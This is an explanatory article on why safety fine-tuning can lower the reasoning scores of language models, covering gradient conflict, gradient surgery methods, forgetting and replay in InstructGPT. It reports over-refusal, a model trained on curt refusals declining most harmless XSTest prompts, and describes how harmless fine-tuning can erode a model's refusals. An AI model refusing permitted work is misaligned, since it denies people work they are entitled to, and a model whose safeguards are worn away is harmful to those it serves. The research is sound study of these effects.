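# Why safety fine-tuning sometimes degrades reasoning and when it need not

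## How safety training can interfere with reasoning

Safety fine-tuning further trains an already capable language model to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. It sometimes makes reasoning models worse at mathematics, science and code, even though the safety examples have nothing to do with those subjects. This drop is called the safety tax, after *Safety Tax* (2025) by Huang, Hu and colleagues, in which the main model lost 7 points of average accuracy with one safety dataset and 31 with another. It is part of the alignment tax, which is any loss of general capability that alignment training causes. The size of the loss varies, and other experiments have found almost none.

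### Reasoning models and how developers train them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of thought, the intermediate steps of a solution, before its answer. OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) made such models widely known. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) notes that they have no obvious difference in structure from ordinary chat models. Developers make them by training a good chat model further. Reasoning and refusing therefore depend on the same weights (the model's adjustable numbers), so training for one can disturb the other.

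Two methods do most of this training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example responses from an outside source, either people or another model. If $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, SFT minimizes

$$L_{SFT} = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\beta}\,[\log \pi(y|x)]$$

where $D$ is the collection of prompts and $\pi_\beta$ the source of the examples. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model write its own responses, scores them with a reward, and minimizes

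$$L_{RL} = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\,[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y|x)]$$

Here $A$, the advantage, is the reward of a response relative to the model's other responses to the same prompt. Training makes responses with above-average reward more likely and those with below-average reward less likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares the two losses in this form and identifies two differences. The responses come from different sources, and only RL explicitly makes bad responses less likely.

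The reward for a mathematics problem can be a simple check of the final answer, but for safety it is usually a verdict from another model. If every response to a harmful prompt complies, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used a related trial-and-error method in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They avoided this problem by adding a safety instruction during training to draw out some refusals, then removing it for the test.

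KL divergence measures how far one model's output probabilities have moved from another's. For distributions $p$ and $q$, it is the average of $\log(p/q)$ under $p$, and it is zero only when the two are identical. If a model split its probability evenly between two answers before training and puts 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other afterward, the divergence from old to new is about 0.51. Developers often add a KL penalty to the loss to keep the new model close to the old one.

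LoRA restricts changes to the weights rather than to the outputs. It freezes each original weight matrix and learns a low-rank matrix to add to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This limits the directions in which training can change the matrix, but not the size of the change in those directions.

### Why safety training often comes last

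Reasoning training tends to make models less safe. Huang and colleagues found that about 17% of a chat model's answers were harmful, compared with about 60% for a reasoning model built on it. A developer who had done the safety work first would therefore have to repeat much of it.

Some of that rise may come from reasoning itself rather than from a change in the weights. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can run with thinking on or off, so Latif and colleagues compared identical weights with and without a chain of thought. Thinking raised the rate of unsafe final answers at all four sizes tested, from 47.1% to 52.8% in the smallest model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest. The differences were significant in paired tests at the three smaller sizes. They also compared two training branches of OLMo 3, an open model. On one benchmark, 7.6% of answers from the final reasoning version were unsafe, compared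 with 3.9% from the ordinary version. However, the two branches differ in data and objectives, so that gap cannot be attributed to reasoning training.

Developers also use this order to get the most out of rewards they can check before turning to rewards that rest on judgment. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) gives this reason for running RL on mathematics, puzzles and code before a final stage on behaviour, although that final stage covered chat, style and instruction following, not safety in particular.

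Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model from the Korean company Upstage, is a clearer case. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), Upstage included safety examples in SFT and then split RL into two phases. The first phase trained the model on about 200,000 prompts in science, code and tool use. The second covered human preferences and safety, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. To protect reasoning during the second phase, Upstage relied on the KL term in DPO and mixed in some of the earlier reasoning prompts (replay). It evidently expected reasoning to degrade without these measures.

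Safety training therefore also takes place before the final stage. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another Korean model whose main SFT stage likewise mixed safety examples with mathematics and code. The safety examples made up 0.88% of all the SFT data. The later stages of RL also trained for safety, always alongside other goals. The developers had found that RL on a single capability often made the model regress on behaviours missing from that stage.

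### The safety tax as a number

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give the tax a formal definition. Let $R_r(x,y)$ score response $y$ to a harmless reasoning problem $x$. The reasoning performance of a model with weights $\theta$ is its expected score,

$$J_r(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\,[R_r(x,y)]$$

and the safety tax is the drop from the weights before safety training, $\theta_0$, to the weights after it:

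$$T_r = \max\big(0,\; J_r(\theta_0) - J_r(\theta)\big)$$

If a correct answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0, a model that drops from 80% to 74% has a tax of 6 points, and a model that improves has a tax of zero. Because improvements count as zero, noise in a benchmark can make the average tax positive even when no model has really changed. For example, if one unchanged model measures 2 points higher and another measures 2 points lower, their average tax is 1 point.

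The definition also does not distinguish between causes of failure. An incorrect derivation, a refusal, and a correct answer in a format the grading program cannot read all score zero.

### What one safety step does to the reasoning loss

The usual explanation of the tax starts from gradients. Let $L_r$ be the loss on reasoning problems and $L_s$ the loss on safety examples. The gradients $g_r$ and $g_s$ list how fast each loss rises as each weight grows, so training moves the weights the opposite way. A safety step of size $\eta$ takes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_s$, and a first-order Taylor expansion gives its effect on reasoning:

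$$L_r(\theta - \eta g_s) = L_r(\theta) - \eta\,\langle g_r, g_s\rangle + O(\eta^2)$$

Everything hangs on the sign of the inner product $\langle g_r, g_s\rangle$. If it is positive, a small safety step lowers the reasoning loss as well. If it is negative, the step raises the reasoning loss, and this is gradient conflict. Researchers usually report it as a cosine,

$$\cos\varphi = \frac{\langle g_r, g_s\rangle}{\|g_r\|\,\|g_s\|}$$

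which runs from 1 for gradients that point the same way to −1 for exact opposites. Conflict is any value below zero.

Suppose a model has only two weights, a reasoning gradient of (1, 0), a safety gradient of (−1, 2) and a step size of 0.1. The inner product of the gradients is 1 × (−1) + 0 × 2 = −1, and their lengths are 1 and √5, so the cosine of the angle between them is about −0.45. The safety step changes the weights by (0.1, −0.2). The reasoning loss rises at rate 1 along the first weight and is flat along the second, so it increases by about 0.1, while the safety loss falls by about 0.5. The increase in reasoning loss comes entirely from the first coordinate of the step. Gradient surgery, a family of remedies, removes such a conflicting component from the step.

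Suppose the developer instead trains on both losses at once with equal weight. The two gradients add up to (0, 2), so to first order the reasoning loss does not change. A step on reasoning alone would have lowered it by 0.1. The difference is the same 0.1 as before, but here the model misses an improvement rather than losing ability it already had. Sun and colleagues also measure their per-step tax against a reasoning-only step, and they get the same leading term, $-\eta\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$.

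The derivation gives the safety tax directly only if $L_r$ is the negative of the expected score. If $L_r$ is the SFT loss on reference solutions, it can rise a little without changing any final answer. The expansion also omits the curvature term, $\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_s^\top H g_s$, where $H$ holds the second derivatives of the reasoning loss. If the curvature along the second weight is 10, a safety gradient of (0, 2) still raises the reasoning loss by 0.2, even though it has no conflict with (1, 0). After long reasoning training, $g_r$ may be close to zero, and curvature could then easily affect the loss more than conflict does. A real run also takes many steps, often with an optimizer that rescales each coordinate, so the raw gradients at one point are weak evidence about where the weights end up.

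### Four explanations for a lower score

At least four things can explain a fall in reasoning scores, and they are easy to confuse. They can also occur together. For example, conflict is a possible mechanism, while negative transfer and forgetting are outcomes it might or might not produce.

If gradient conflict is the cause, reasoning loss should rise on the steps where the inner product is negative, safety datasets with more conflict should do more damage, and removing the conflicting component should prevent most of the loss. Conflict is common, and *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports negative inner products between the gradients for safety and for a user's own task in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. Its link to damage is less certain. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse case, where harmless fine-tuning destroys a model's refusals. They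 picked training examples with high conflict, with low conflict or at random, and all three choices broke safety to a comparable degree. They conclude that conflict is sufficient for the collapse but not necessary. That result may not carry over to reasoning, because in their measurements refusal depended on a few directions in the weights, while general knowledge was less concentrated and degraded far less under the same amount of fine-tuning.

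Negative transfer means that a model ends up worse at one task because it was also trained on another. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (Mueller, Dredze and Andrews, 2024) defines transfer as the jointly trained model's score on unseen examples minus the score of a model trained on that task alone. Measuring transfer to reasoning therefore requires a control model trained only on reasoning, and *Deep Safe Multi-Task Learning* (2021) adds the condition that the two models have similar architectures. If safety training causes negative transfer, a model trained on safety and reasoning data together will score lower on reasoning than the control, even though it sees reasoning examples throughout training.

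Conflict between tasks is the usual explanation here too, and *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) lists it as a possible cause. When Mueller and colleagues varied which tasks were trained together, more conflict was associated with worse optimization, but it had little or no correlation with performance on unseen examples. Their networks were mostly image classifiers with a separate output layer for each task, whereas a language model writes proofs and refusals through the same outputs. The finding is therefore only a reason not to assume that conflict hurts performance on unseen examples.

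Forgetting is the loss of an earlier skill during later training that does not include it. To measure it here, the model should be compared with itself before safety training. If forgetting explains the drop in reasoning, the drop should grow as safety training moves the model further from its starting point, and replaying reasoning problems should shrink it. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this distance as the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image task and 71% in their language models. They also found that SFT caused more forgetting than RL at equal performance on the new task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) links this to RL's use of the model's own samples. None of the language-model experiments used refusal as the new task, so the prediction that these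 results extend to safety training still needs to be checked.

The remaining possibility is that the model can still reason but doesn't show it, because it refuses or answers without working through the steps. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a small Qwen3 model trained on fixed, immediate refusals refused 83.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, and its reasoning average also dropped. But XSTest prompts are designed to look dangerous, unlike algebra problems, so the refusals there do not account for the drop in reasoning.

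Safety training may also lower scores by teaching a model to skip its reasoning steps, which is easy to overlook. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a distilled DeepSeek model that finished a block of reasoning for 249 of 288 harmful requests. After fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data, it did so in at most 50 of 676 test answers. That data was not safety data, but training on curt refusals could plausibly have the same effect because they also lack reasoning steps. If skipped reasoning explains a lower score, the transcripts should contain refusals or missing chains of thought, and prompting the model to reason or briefly retraining it should restore most of the score.

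Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, ran the retraining test on facts about invented people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on new people. After they retrained the model on half of the old questions, accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100%, so the model had kept the knowledge. Yet the gradients for the old and new tasks had pointed in opposite directions at the start of the new training, so strong gradient conflict and a collapse in scores can both occur without a loss of knowledge. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, argue more generally that accuracy at a single moment cannot distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge. In their experiments, recall of old facts collapsed and then partly recovered while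 the model trained on new facts alone, before a slower, lasting decline.

Reasoning is harder to test this way than factual recall. A model cannot work out one invented person's birthday from another's, so recovery on the held-out half had to come from memory. But practice on some algebra problems helps with others, so a recovered score might reflect newly learned skill. A fair test would give the same short retraining to the chat model from before the reasoning stage and compare the two models' scores.

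## Gradient surgery and the plain weighted sum

If gradient conflict causes the safety tax, removing the conflicting part of each update should prevent it. Researchers in multi-task learning, which trains one network on several tasks at once, have argued about this idea since 2020. Early results looked impressive, but in later experiments with better-tuned baselines, the method mostly did no better than simply adding up the task losses.

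### How PCGrad edits the gradients

The best-known form of gradient surgery is PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", which Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each task.
2. Take the inner product of each pair. If it is zero or positive, leave both gradients alone.
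3. If it is negative, subtract from each gradient its component along the other:

$$g_i' = g_i - \frac{\langle g_i, g_j\rangle}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j$$

4. Add up the edited gradients and pass the total to the usual optimizer.

With more than two tasks, step 3 runs through the other tasks in random order.

In the earlier example, the reasoning gradient is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (−1, 2). Their inner product is −1. The squared length of the safety gradient is 5, so the reasoning gradient becomes (1, 0) + (1/5)(−1, 2) = (0.8, 0.4). The squared length of the reasoning gradient is 1, so the safety gradient becomes (−1, 2) + (1, 0) = (0, 2). The total is (0.8, 2.4). With a step size of 0.1, this lowers the reasoning loss by about 0.08 and the safety loss by about 0.4. The plain sum, (0, 2), lowers the safety loss by about the same amount but does not lower the reasoning loss.

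That gain comes partly from taking a bigger step. The vector (0.8, 2.4) is 2 times the reasoning gradient plus 1.2 times the safety gradient. A plain sum with the same total weight would put 1.6 on each and lower the safety loss by 0.64. So PCGrad has enlarged the step and shifted weight from safety to reasoning. More generally, *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves that PCGrad always amounts to reweighting the task losses, with weights that change from step to step.

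### When conflict does harm

Yu and colleagues hypothesized that conflict between gradients does harm when it coincides with a large difference in gradient size and high curvature. They did not argue that conflict is harmful by itself, since the sum of the gradients is still the right direction for lowering the combined loss. When all three conditions hold, the larger gradient dominates the update. Because the loss curves sharply, the step improves the dominant task less than its gradient predicts and damages the other task more. In a toy problem with two weights and two steep valleys, the optimizer Adam stalled at a point where all three conditions held, while Adam with PCGrad kept going.

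They also proved a sufficient condition for one PCGrad step to reach a combined loss at least as low as one ordinary step does. The cosine between the gradients must be no greater than −Φ, where

$$\Phi = \frac{2\,\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}{\|g_1\|^2 + \|g_2\|^2}$$

Φ is 1 for gradients of equal length and approaches 0 as their lengths diverge. In the example, Φ is about 0.75 and the cosine is −0.45, so the condition fails. If one gradient were ten times as long as the other, a cosine of −0.2 would satisfy it.

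The theorem also requires high curvature and a large step. If the curvature along the combined gradient is at least ℓ, the step size must be at least 2/ℓ, and usually more. An ordinary gradient step of that size overshoots so far that it does not lower the combined loss. The theorem therefore shows that PCGrad can help when the step is too large for plain gradient descent, but not whether it helps at a well-chosen step size.

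On Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, an agent trained with PCGrad learned all 10 tasks in the smaller version and about 70% of the 50 tasks in the larger one. A single network trained without PCGrad learned fewer than half the tasks in each version. Separate agents for each task eventually did as well as PCGrad, but they needed about 2 million more samples on the smaller version and 15 million more on the larger. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset divided here into 20 tasks, PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for independent networks.

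### Pareto optimality and shared optima

A setting of the weights is Pareto optimal if no other setting does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Together these settings form the Pareto front. Moving along the front usually improves one task and worsens another, which is a true trade-off. But sometimes a single setting is best for every task, so there is no trade-off.

The gradients at one step do not reveal which of these situations applies. Suppose a model has two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, both currently equal to 1, and the reasoning loss is $\tfrac12 w_1^2$. Its gradient is (1, 0). Now consider two possible safety losses:

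$$L_A = \tfrac12 (w_1 - 2w_2)^2 \qquad\qquad L_B = \tfrac12 (w_1 - 2)^2 + \tfrac12 (w_2 + 1)^2$$

Both safety losses have the gradient (−1, 2) at this point, so both conflict with reasoning to the same degree. With $L_A$, the safety and reasoning losses are both zero when both weights are zero, and gradient descent on the plain sum gets there. With $L_B$, the safety loss is lowest at $w_1 = 2$ and the reasoning loss at $w_1 = 0$, so no choice of weights minimizes both. A negative cosine at the current weights is therefore weak evidence about the best result the model could reach.

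Kurin and colleagues state more generally that if a network has enough capacity to reach the lowest possible loss on every task at once, and training finds the minimum of the summed loss, then that point is also the minimum for each task. Language models have billions of weights, and harmful requests rarely resemble algebra problems, so one setting of the weights could plausibly serve both safety and reasoning. But when safety fine-tuning includes no reasoning examples, its loss has no term for reasoning, so it can move the model away from a shared optimum.

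When the trade-off is real, PCGrad gives the developer no control over the balance between the tasks. With $L_B$, the Pareto front is the line from (0, −1) to (2, −1). Between its ends, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so the projections reduce both to zero and training stops wherever it first meets the front.

CAGrad, or conflict-averse gradient descent, addresses this problem. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, start from the average gradient $g_0$ and search nearby for the update $d$ that gives the least-improved task the most progress:

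$$\max_{d}\; \min_i\, \langle g_i, d\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|$$

At $c = 0$, CAGrad is ordinary gradient descent. For any $c$ below 1, it converges to a stationary point of the average loss if the step size is small enough. In the example, the average gradient is (0, 1), and CAGrad with $c = 0.5$ changes it to (0.5, 1). The reasoning loss then falls too, but the safety loss falls a quarter more slowly.

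On the 10-task version of Meta-World, CAGrad succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 72% for PCGrad and 49% for a shared network with no surgery. On the 50-task version, they succeeded 52%, 50% and 36% of the time. Training a separate agent for each task worked better than all three methods, with success rates of 90% and 74%. PCGrad's 72% was well below the result in the original PCGrad paper, which reported solving all 10 tasks. This was an early sign that the results depended heavily on the details of training.

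### The challenge from better baselines

Kurin and colleagues suspected that earlier papers had not trained the plain sum carefully enough. They compared it with PCGrad and four other specialized methods on three image datasets and Meta-World. They trained the plain sum with standard single-task techniques, such as weight decay and dropout, which limit overfitting. They chose models on validation data and reported results on separate test data, which several earlier papers had not done.

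None of the specialized methods consistently beat the plain sum. On Meta-World, where PCGrad's advantage had been largest, the gap closed once the researchers normalized the rewards, stored more past experience and added regularization. PCGrad's average was slightly higher on the 50-task version, but not significantly.

PCGrad needs a separate gradient for every task, which sometimes made it much slower than the plain sum. On CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 attributes to predict, it was about 35 times slower. A run on the 50 robot tasks took more than a week instead of about 15 hours. The slowdown is a weaker objection for safety training, which might involve only two losses. On CityScapes, a street-scene dataset with two tasks, PCGrad added about 30% to the running time.

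They proposed that the specialized methods act as regularizers. Without weight decay or dropout on CelebA, the plain sum quickly drove the training loss of every task toward its minimum, so conflict was evidently not stopping the network from learning all 40 tasks. The network was overfitting, and the specialized methods only delayed this, as weight decay did with much less computation. This explanation fits the weak link that Mueller and colleagues found between conflict and performance on unseen examples.

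Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, reached a similar conclusion using translation, which is closer to language modeling. They trained small transformers to translate English into French and one other language. To trace the Pareto front, they varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90% and tried six learning rates for each share, training 54 models per language pair. They then checked whether PCGrad or four other methods could get beyond that front.

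For French with Chinese and French with German, every specialized method landed on the same trade-off front as fixed weights. The task weights implied by most of these methods barely changed during training, so in practice they behaved like fixed weights. Making the network deeper improved the whole front and took roughly as much computation as handling the gradients separately.

The result was different for Romanian, which had only about 610,000 training examples, compared with 41 million for French. The training losses showed a clear trade-off between the two languages, but it disappeared on test data, where one sampling ratio, about 30 to 70, gave the best results for both. The specialized methods stayed near equal weights and did significantly worse.

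Xin and colleagues also showed how easily a weak baseline can produce an apparent gain. On CelebA, the plain sum averaged 9.23% test error and PCGrad 9.35%, but published errors for the plain sum alone ranged from 8.71% to 9.99%. In the translation experiments, changing which three learning rates were tried affected the best result six to seven times as much as changing the random seed. Repeating a run with several seeds, as careful papers do, would not reveal a weak baseline.

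The two critiques differ on how much tuning the plain sum needs. Kurin and colleagues found that equal weights were enough with good regularization. Xin and colleagues found that the weights mattered on CityScapes, where most of the best models were trained with less than 0.2 of the total weight on the segmentation task. Kurin and colleagues replied that the results were complementary, since adjusting the weights also affects how well a network generalizes.

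Gradient surgery could still help elsewhere. Neither group tested CAGrad, and Kurin and colleagues allow that the plain sum may fall short in some settings. The plain sum may also be unable to reach some trade-offs. Minimizing it with positive weights always gives a Pareto-optimal point, but varying the weights is guaranteed to reach every such point only when the losses are convex, and neural network losses are not.

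Some newer methods, such as NSPO, OGPSA and SAVeR², project safety updates away from reasoning, and others apply PCGrad to safety training itself. Where reasoning data is available, comparing these methods only with safety-only training is a weak test. They should also outperform training on a mixture of safety and reasoning examples whose proportions and learning rate have been tuned with equal care.

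### How model size changes which tasks clash

Whether two tasks harm each other also depends on the network. Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, trained networks on every combination of five vision tasks and compared each pair with two single-task networks of half the size. Training alongside semantic segmentation made edge detection about 35% worse in a small network but about 28% better in a larger one. Across all pairs, the effects in the small and large networks were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08).

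Pairing tasks worked less well with less data, although a common assumption is that sharing helps most when data is scarce. With 5% of the training images, most tasks did worse when paired than when trained alone. Pairing also affected the two tasks unequally. Training with surface-orientation prediction improved the other task in 15 of 16 cases, but the orientation predictions themselves tended to get worse.

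If language models behave similarly, a safety tax measured on a model with 1.5 billion parameters is a poor predictor of the tax on a much larger one. Evidence that reasoning practice improves safety would also not imply anything about how safety training affects reasoning.

### How often safety gradients conflict in language models

The available measurements mostly come from the opposite problem, where a customer fine-tunes a safe model and the provider wants to keep its refusals. *NeuronGuard* measured its "large fraction" of conflicting steps on a Llama model learning to classify the sentiment of film reviews.

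Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, measured the average cosine between the customer's gradient and the safety gradient while varying how much of the customer's data was harmful:

| Harmful share of the customer's data | Average cosine with the safety gradient |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 |
| 25% | −0.05 |
| 50% | −0.09 |
| 75% | −0.13 |
| 100% | −0.16 |

Harmless data produced no conflict on average. Conflict appeared only when the data trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which directly contradicts the safety examples. Ordinary mathematics or code training contains no such contradiction.

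The two papers do not necessarily disagree. In a space with billions of dimensions, two unrelated gradients are almost perpendicular, and the cosine between them is negative about half the time. The average cosine can therefore be near zero even if the gradients conflict at a large fraction of steps. The frequency of conflict is also unhelpful on its own, since a cosine of −0.001 counts the same as one of −0.5. Even at a cosine of −0.16, projecting out the conflicting component shortens a gradient by only 1.3%. That component could still matter if it pointed the same way for thousands of steps, but the average cosine does not reveal whether it did.

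SafeGrad applies gradient surgery to this problem by removing the part of the customer's gradient that conflicts with the safety gradient. When a quarter of the data was harmful, the resulting model gave unsafe answers to 4.2% of harmful prompts, compared with 37.5% for a model trained by mixing safety examples into the data. Accuracy on the customer's task was almost the same, at 93.9% with SafeGrad and 94.3% with mixing.

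Projection may not account for all of this large difference. SafeGrad also replaces fixed refusals with a KL loss that keeps the model's outputs on safety prompts close to the original model's. At every step, it uses a batch of safety examples with the same weight as the customer's batch. Pooling this experiment's 100 safety examples with its 1,000 customer examples would instead make safety only about 9% of the data. A fair weighted-sum baseline would use the same KL loss and tune the weight on safety.

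The optimizer can also undo the surgery. Adam rescales each coordinate by its recent typical size, which can change the angle between vectors. For instance, a projected safety gradient of (−1, 2) is perpendicular to a reasoning gradient of (2, 1). If rescaling turns it into (−1, 1), its inner product with the reasoning gradient becomes −1, so the two conflict again. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) studies a simplified setting without this rescaling, in which random noise stands in for the optimizer's lag behind the current gradients. Even without rescaling, the final step was much less likely to be conflict-free when the gradients conflicted severely or the lag was large. Larger models helped, but only gradually.

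### Mixing tasks or training them in turn

A more direct test of the plain sum on reasoning models comes from Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*. They trained two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on mathematics, science, logic and code, either with all the data mixed together or with one subject after another. For comparison, they also trained a separate model for each subject. The table gives the change in average accuracy from the starting model, in percentage points:

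| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, separate models | +5.5 | +3.8 |
| SFT, mixed | +5.2 | +4.7 |
| SFT, one subject after another | −8.3 | −11.7 |
| RL, separate models | +9.3 | +6.5 |
| RL, mixed | +8.9 | +5.6 |
| RL, one subject after another | +10.2 | +7.5 |

Mixed SFT without gradient surgery kept nearly all the gains of separate training in the smaller model and exceeded them in the larger one. One set of weights could therefore serve all four subjects, even though Zhu and colleagues found that the total weight changes from SFT on single subjects overlapped substantially, and that some, such as those for mathematics and code, pointed in opposite directions. Finding those weights required training on the subjects together, since adding up the separately trained SFT changes left both models well below their starting points.

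Supervised safety training after reasoning training resembles the staged SFT runs, so these results suggest that it will degrade reasoning and that mixing in reasoning data will prevent much of the loss. But none of the four subjects was safety. Refusals are shorter and more uniform than solutions to science or coding problems, so learning them could do less damage or more.

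## InstructGPT and the first measured losses

Before reasoning models existed, developers were already measuring how much capability models lost in alignment training, and mixing in data from earlier training to reduce the loss. Studies from 2021 to 2023 mostly trained chat models to be helpful as well as harmless, then tested them on reading, translation and exam questions. They therefore measured the broader alignment tax rather than the safety tax, but several remedies that developers now use on reasoning models date from this period.

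### The tax from a prompt

In December 2021, Askell, Bai and colleagues described the alignment tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* as a general concern that aligned models may be weaker than unaligned ones. Their alignment method, developed at Anthropic, was only a long prompt containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate but never had to refuse anything. To measure the tax, they ran the same model with and without the prompt.

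They also trained the effect of the prompt into the weights, which they called context distillation. If $p_0$ is the original model, $C$ the prompt and $X$ ordinary text, the new model $p_\theta$ minimizes

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X|C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

so that it behaves without the prompt as the original did with it.

The alignment tax depended on the size of the model. On two tests of Python coding, the prompt made small models significantly worse but made the 13-billion- and 52-billion-parameter models noticeably better. On Lambada, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt and the distilled version both slightly lowered scores at every size, though changing the test's format affected scores much more.

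Gradient conflict cannot explain the loss on the coding tests, because a prompt does not change the weights. Askell and colleagues suggested that the long prompt confused the small models. They also cautioned that stronger alignment methods might still reduce performance.

### What InstructGPT lost

OpenAI found such a cost a few months later. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, March 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors wrote example responses for SFT and then ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used an RL algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train the language model to earn a higher reward.

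The contractors who labeled InstructGPT's training data put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so the fine-tuning was not refusal training. The model usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful.

People preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but PPO lowered its scores on several public benchmarks. The table gives results for the models with 175 billion parameters when the prompt included worked examples. OpenAI designed the PPO-ptx variant to prevent these losses.

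| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading with some arithmetic (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC, questions in a dialogue (F1) | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, common sense (% correct) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

SQuADv2 and DROP each have roughly 10,000 questions, so noise does not explain these drops. Other scores rose. On RTE, a small test of whether one statement follows from another, PPO raised accuracy from 61% to 71%.

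Answer format probably explains part of the loss. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2. That put PPO-ptx 12 points behind GPT-3, compared with only 2 points when the prompt included examples. F1 measures word overlap with a short reference answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences loses points even when it is right. Examples in the prompt show the model the expected format. But they did not close the gap for the plain PPO model, so format is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

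It is also unclear how much of the damage came from RL. The table compares each model with GPT-3 before any fine-tuning. A separate model trained only with SFT scored 15.8 on DROP without examples in the prompt, so SFT may have caused much of the decline on that benchmark. But that model trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs, whereas OpenAI started RL from a model trained for two epochs with 10% pretraining data mixed in.

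### Replaying the pretraining data

PPO-ptx adds a term for pretraining text to the usual RLHF objective. With $r$ as the reward, $\pi$ as the model in training and $\pi_{SFT}$ as the model at the start of RL, it maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{SFT}(y|x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{pretrain}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

The β term is a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. The γ term rewards the model for still predicting text $z$ from GPT-3's original training data. OpenAI set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining examples for every RL episode. Plain PPO is the same objective with γ set to zero.

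At each step, OpenAI computed the PPO and pretraining gradients separately and took their weighted sum, without gradient surgery. This was the first use of replay to reduce the alignment tax, although continual learning researchers already used it to stop networks from forgetting earlier tasks.

Ouyang and colleagues compared replay with a stronger KL penalty on their smallest model (1.3 billion parameters). Setting γ to 20 or more reversed the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP, with only a small drop in reward. With γ at zero, they raised β as far as 2.0, 100 times its default. The reward fell significantly, and scores on the two benchmarks still did not fully recover. Measuring the penalty from GPT-3 instead of from the SFT model made little difference.

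A plausible reason is that the KL penalty applies only to the model's responses to customers' prompts. If those prompts contain few French sentences or DROP passages, the penalty does not directly constrain how the model handles them. Pretraining text is much more varied. This suggests that a KL penalty computed only on harmful requests might do little to preserve mathematical ability.

Replay did not stop the decline completely. When OpenAI trained the small model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

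### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed almost no change in the average exam score after RLHF. On the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. The prompts contained worked examples, and the model wrote an explanation before choosing an answer, which should have limited the effect of any change in format.

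Scores on individual exams changed much more, but many of the exams were short. The AP Microeconomics score fell by 13 percentage points, or 4 questions out of 30, and the AP Chemistry score rose by 13 points, or 8 questions out of 60. The published percentages and question counts imply that both versions answered 142 of 233 questions correctly across the six mathematics and statistics exams. With so few questions, a true loss of several points could still go unnoticed.

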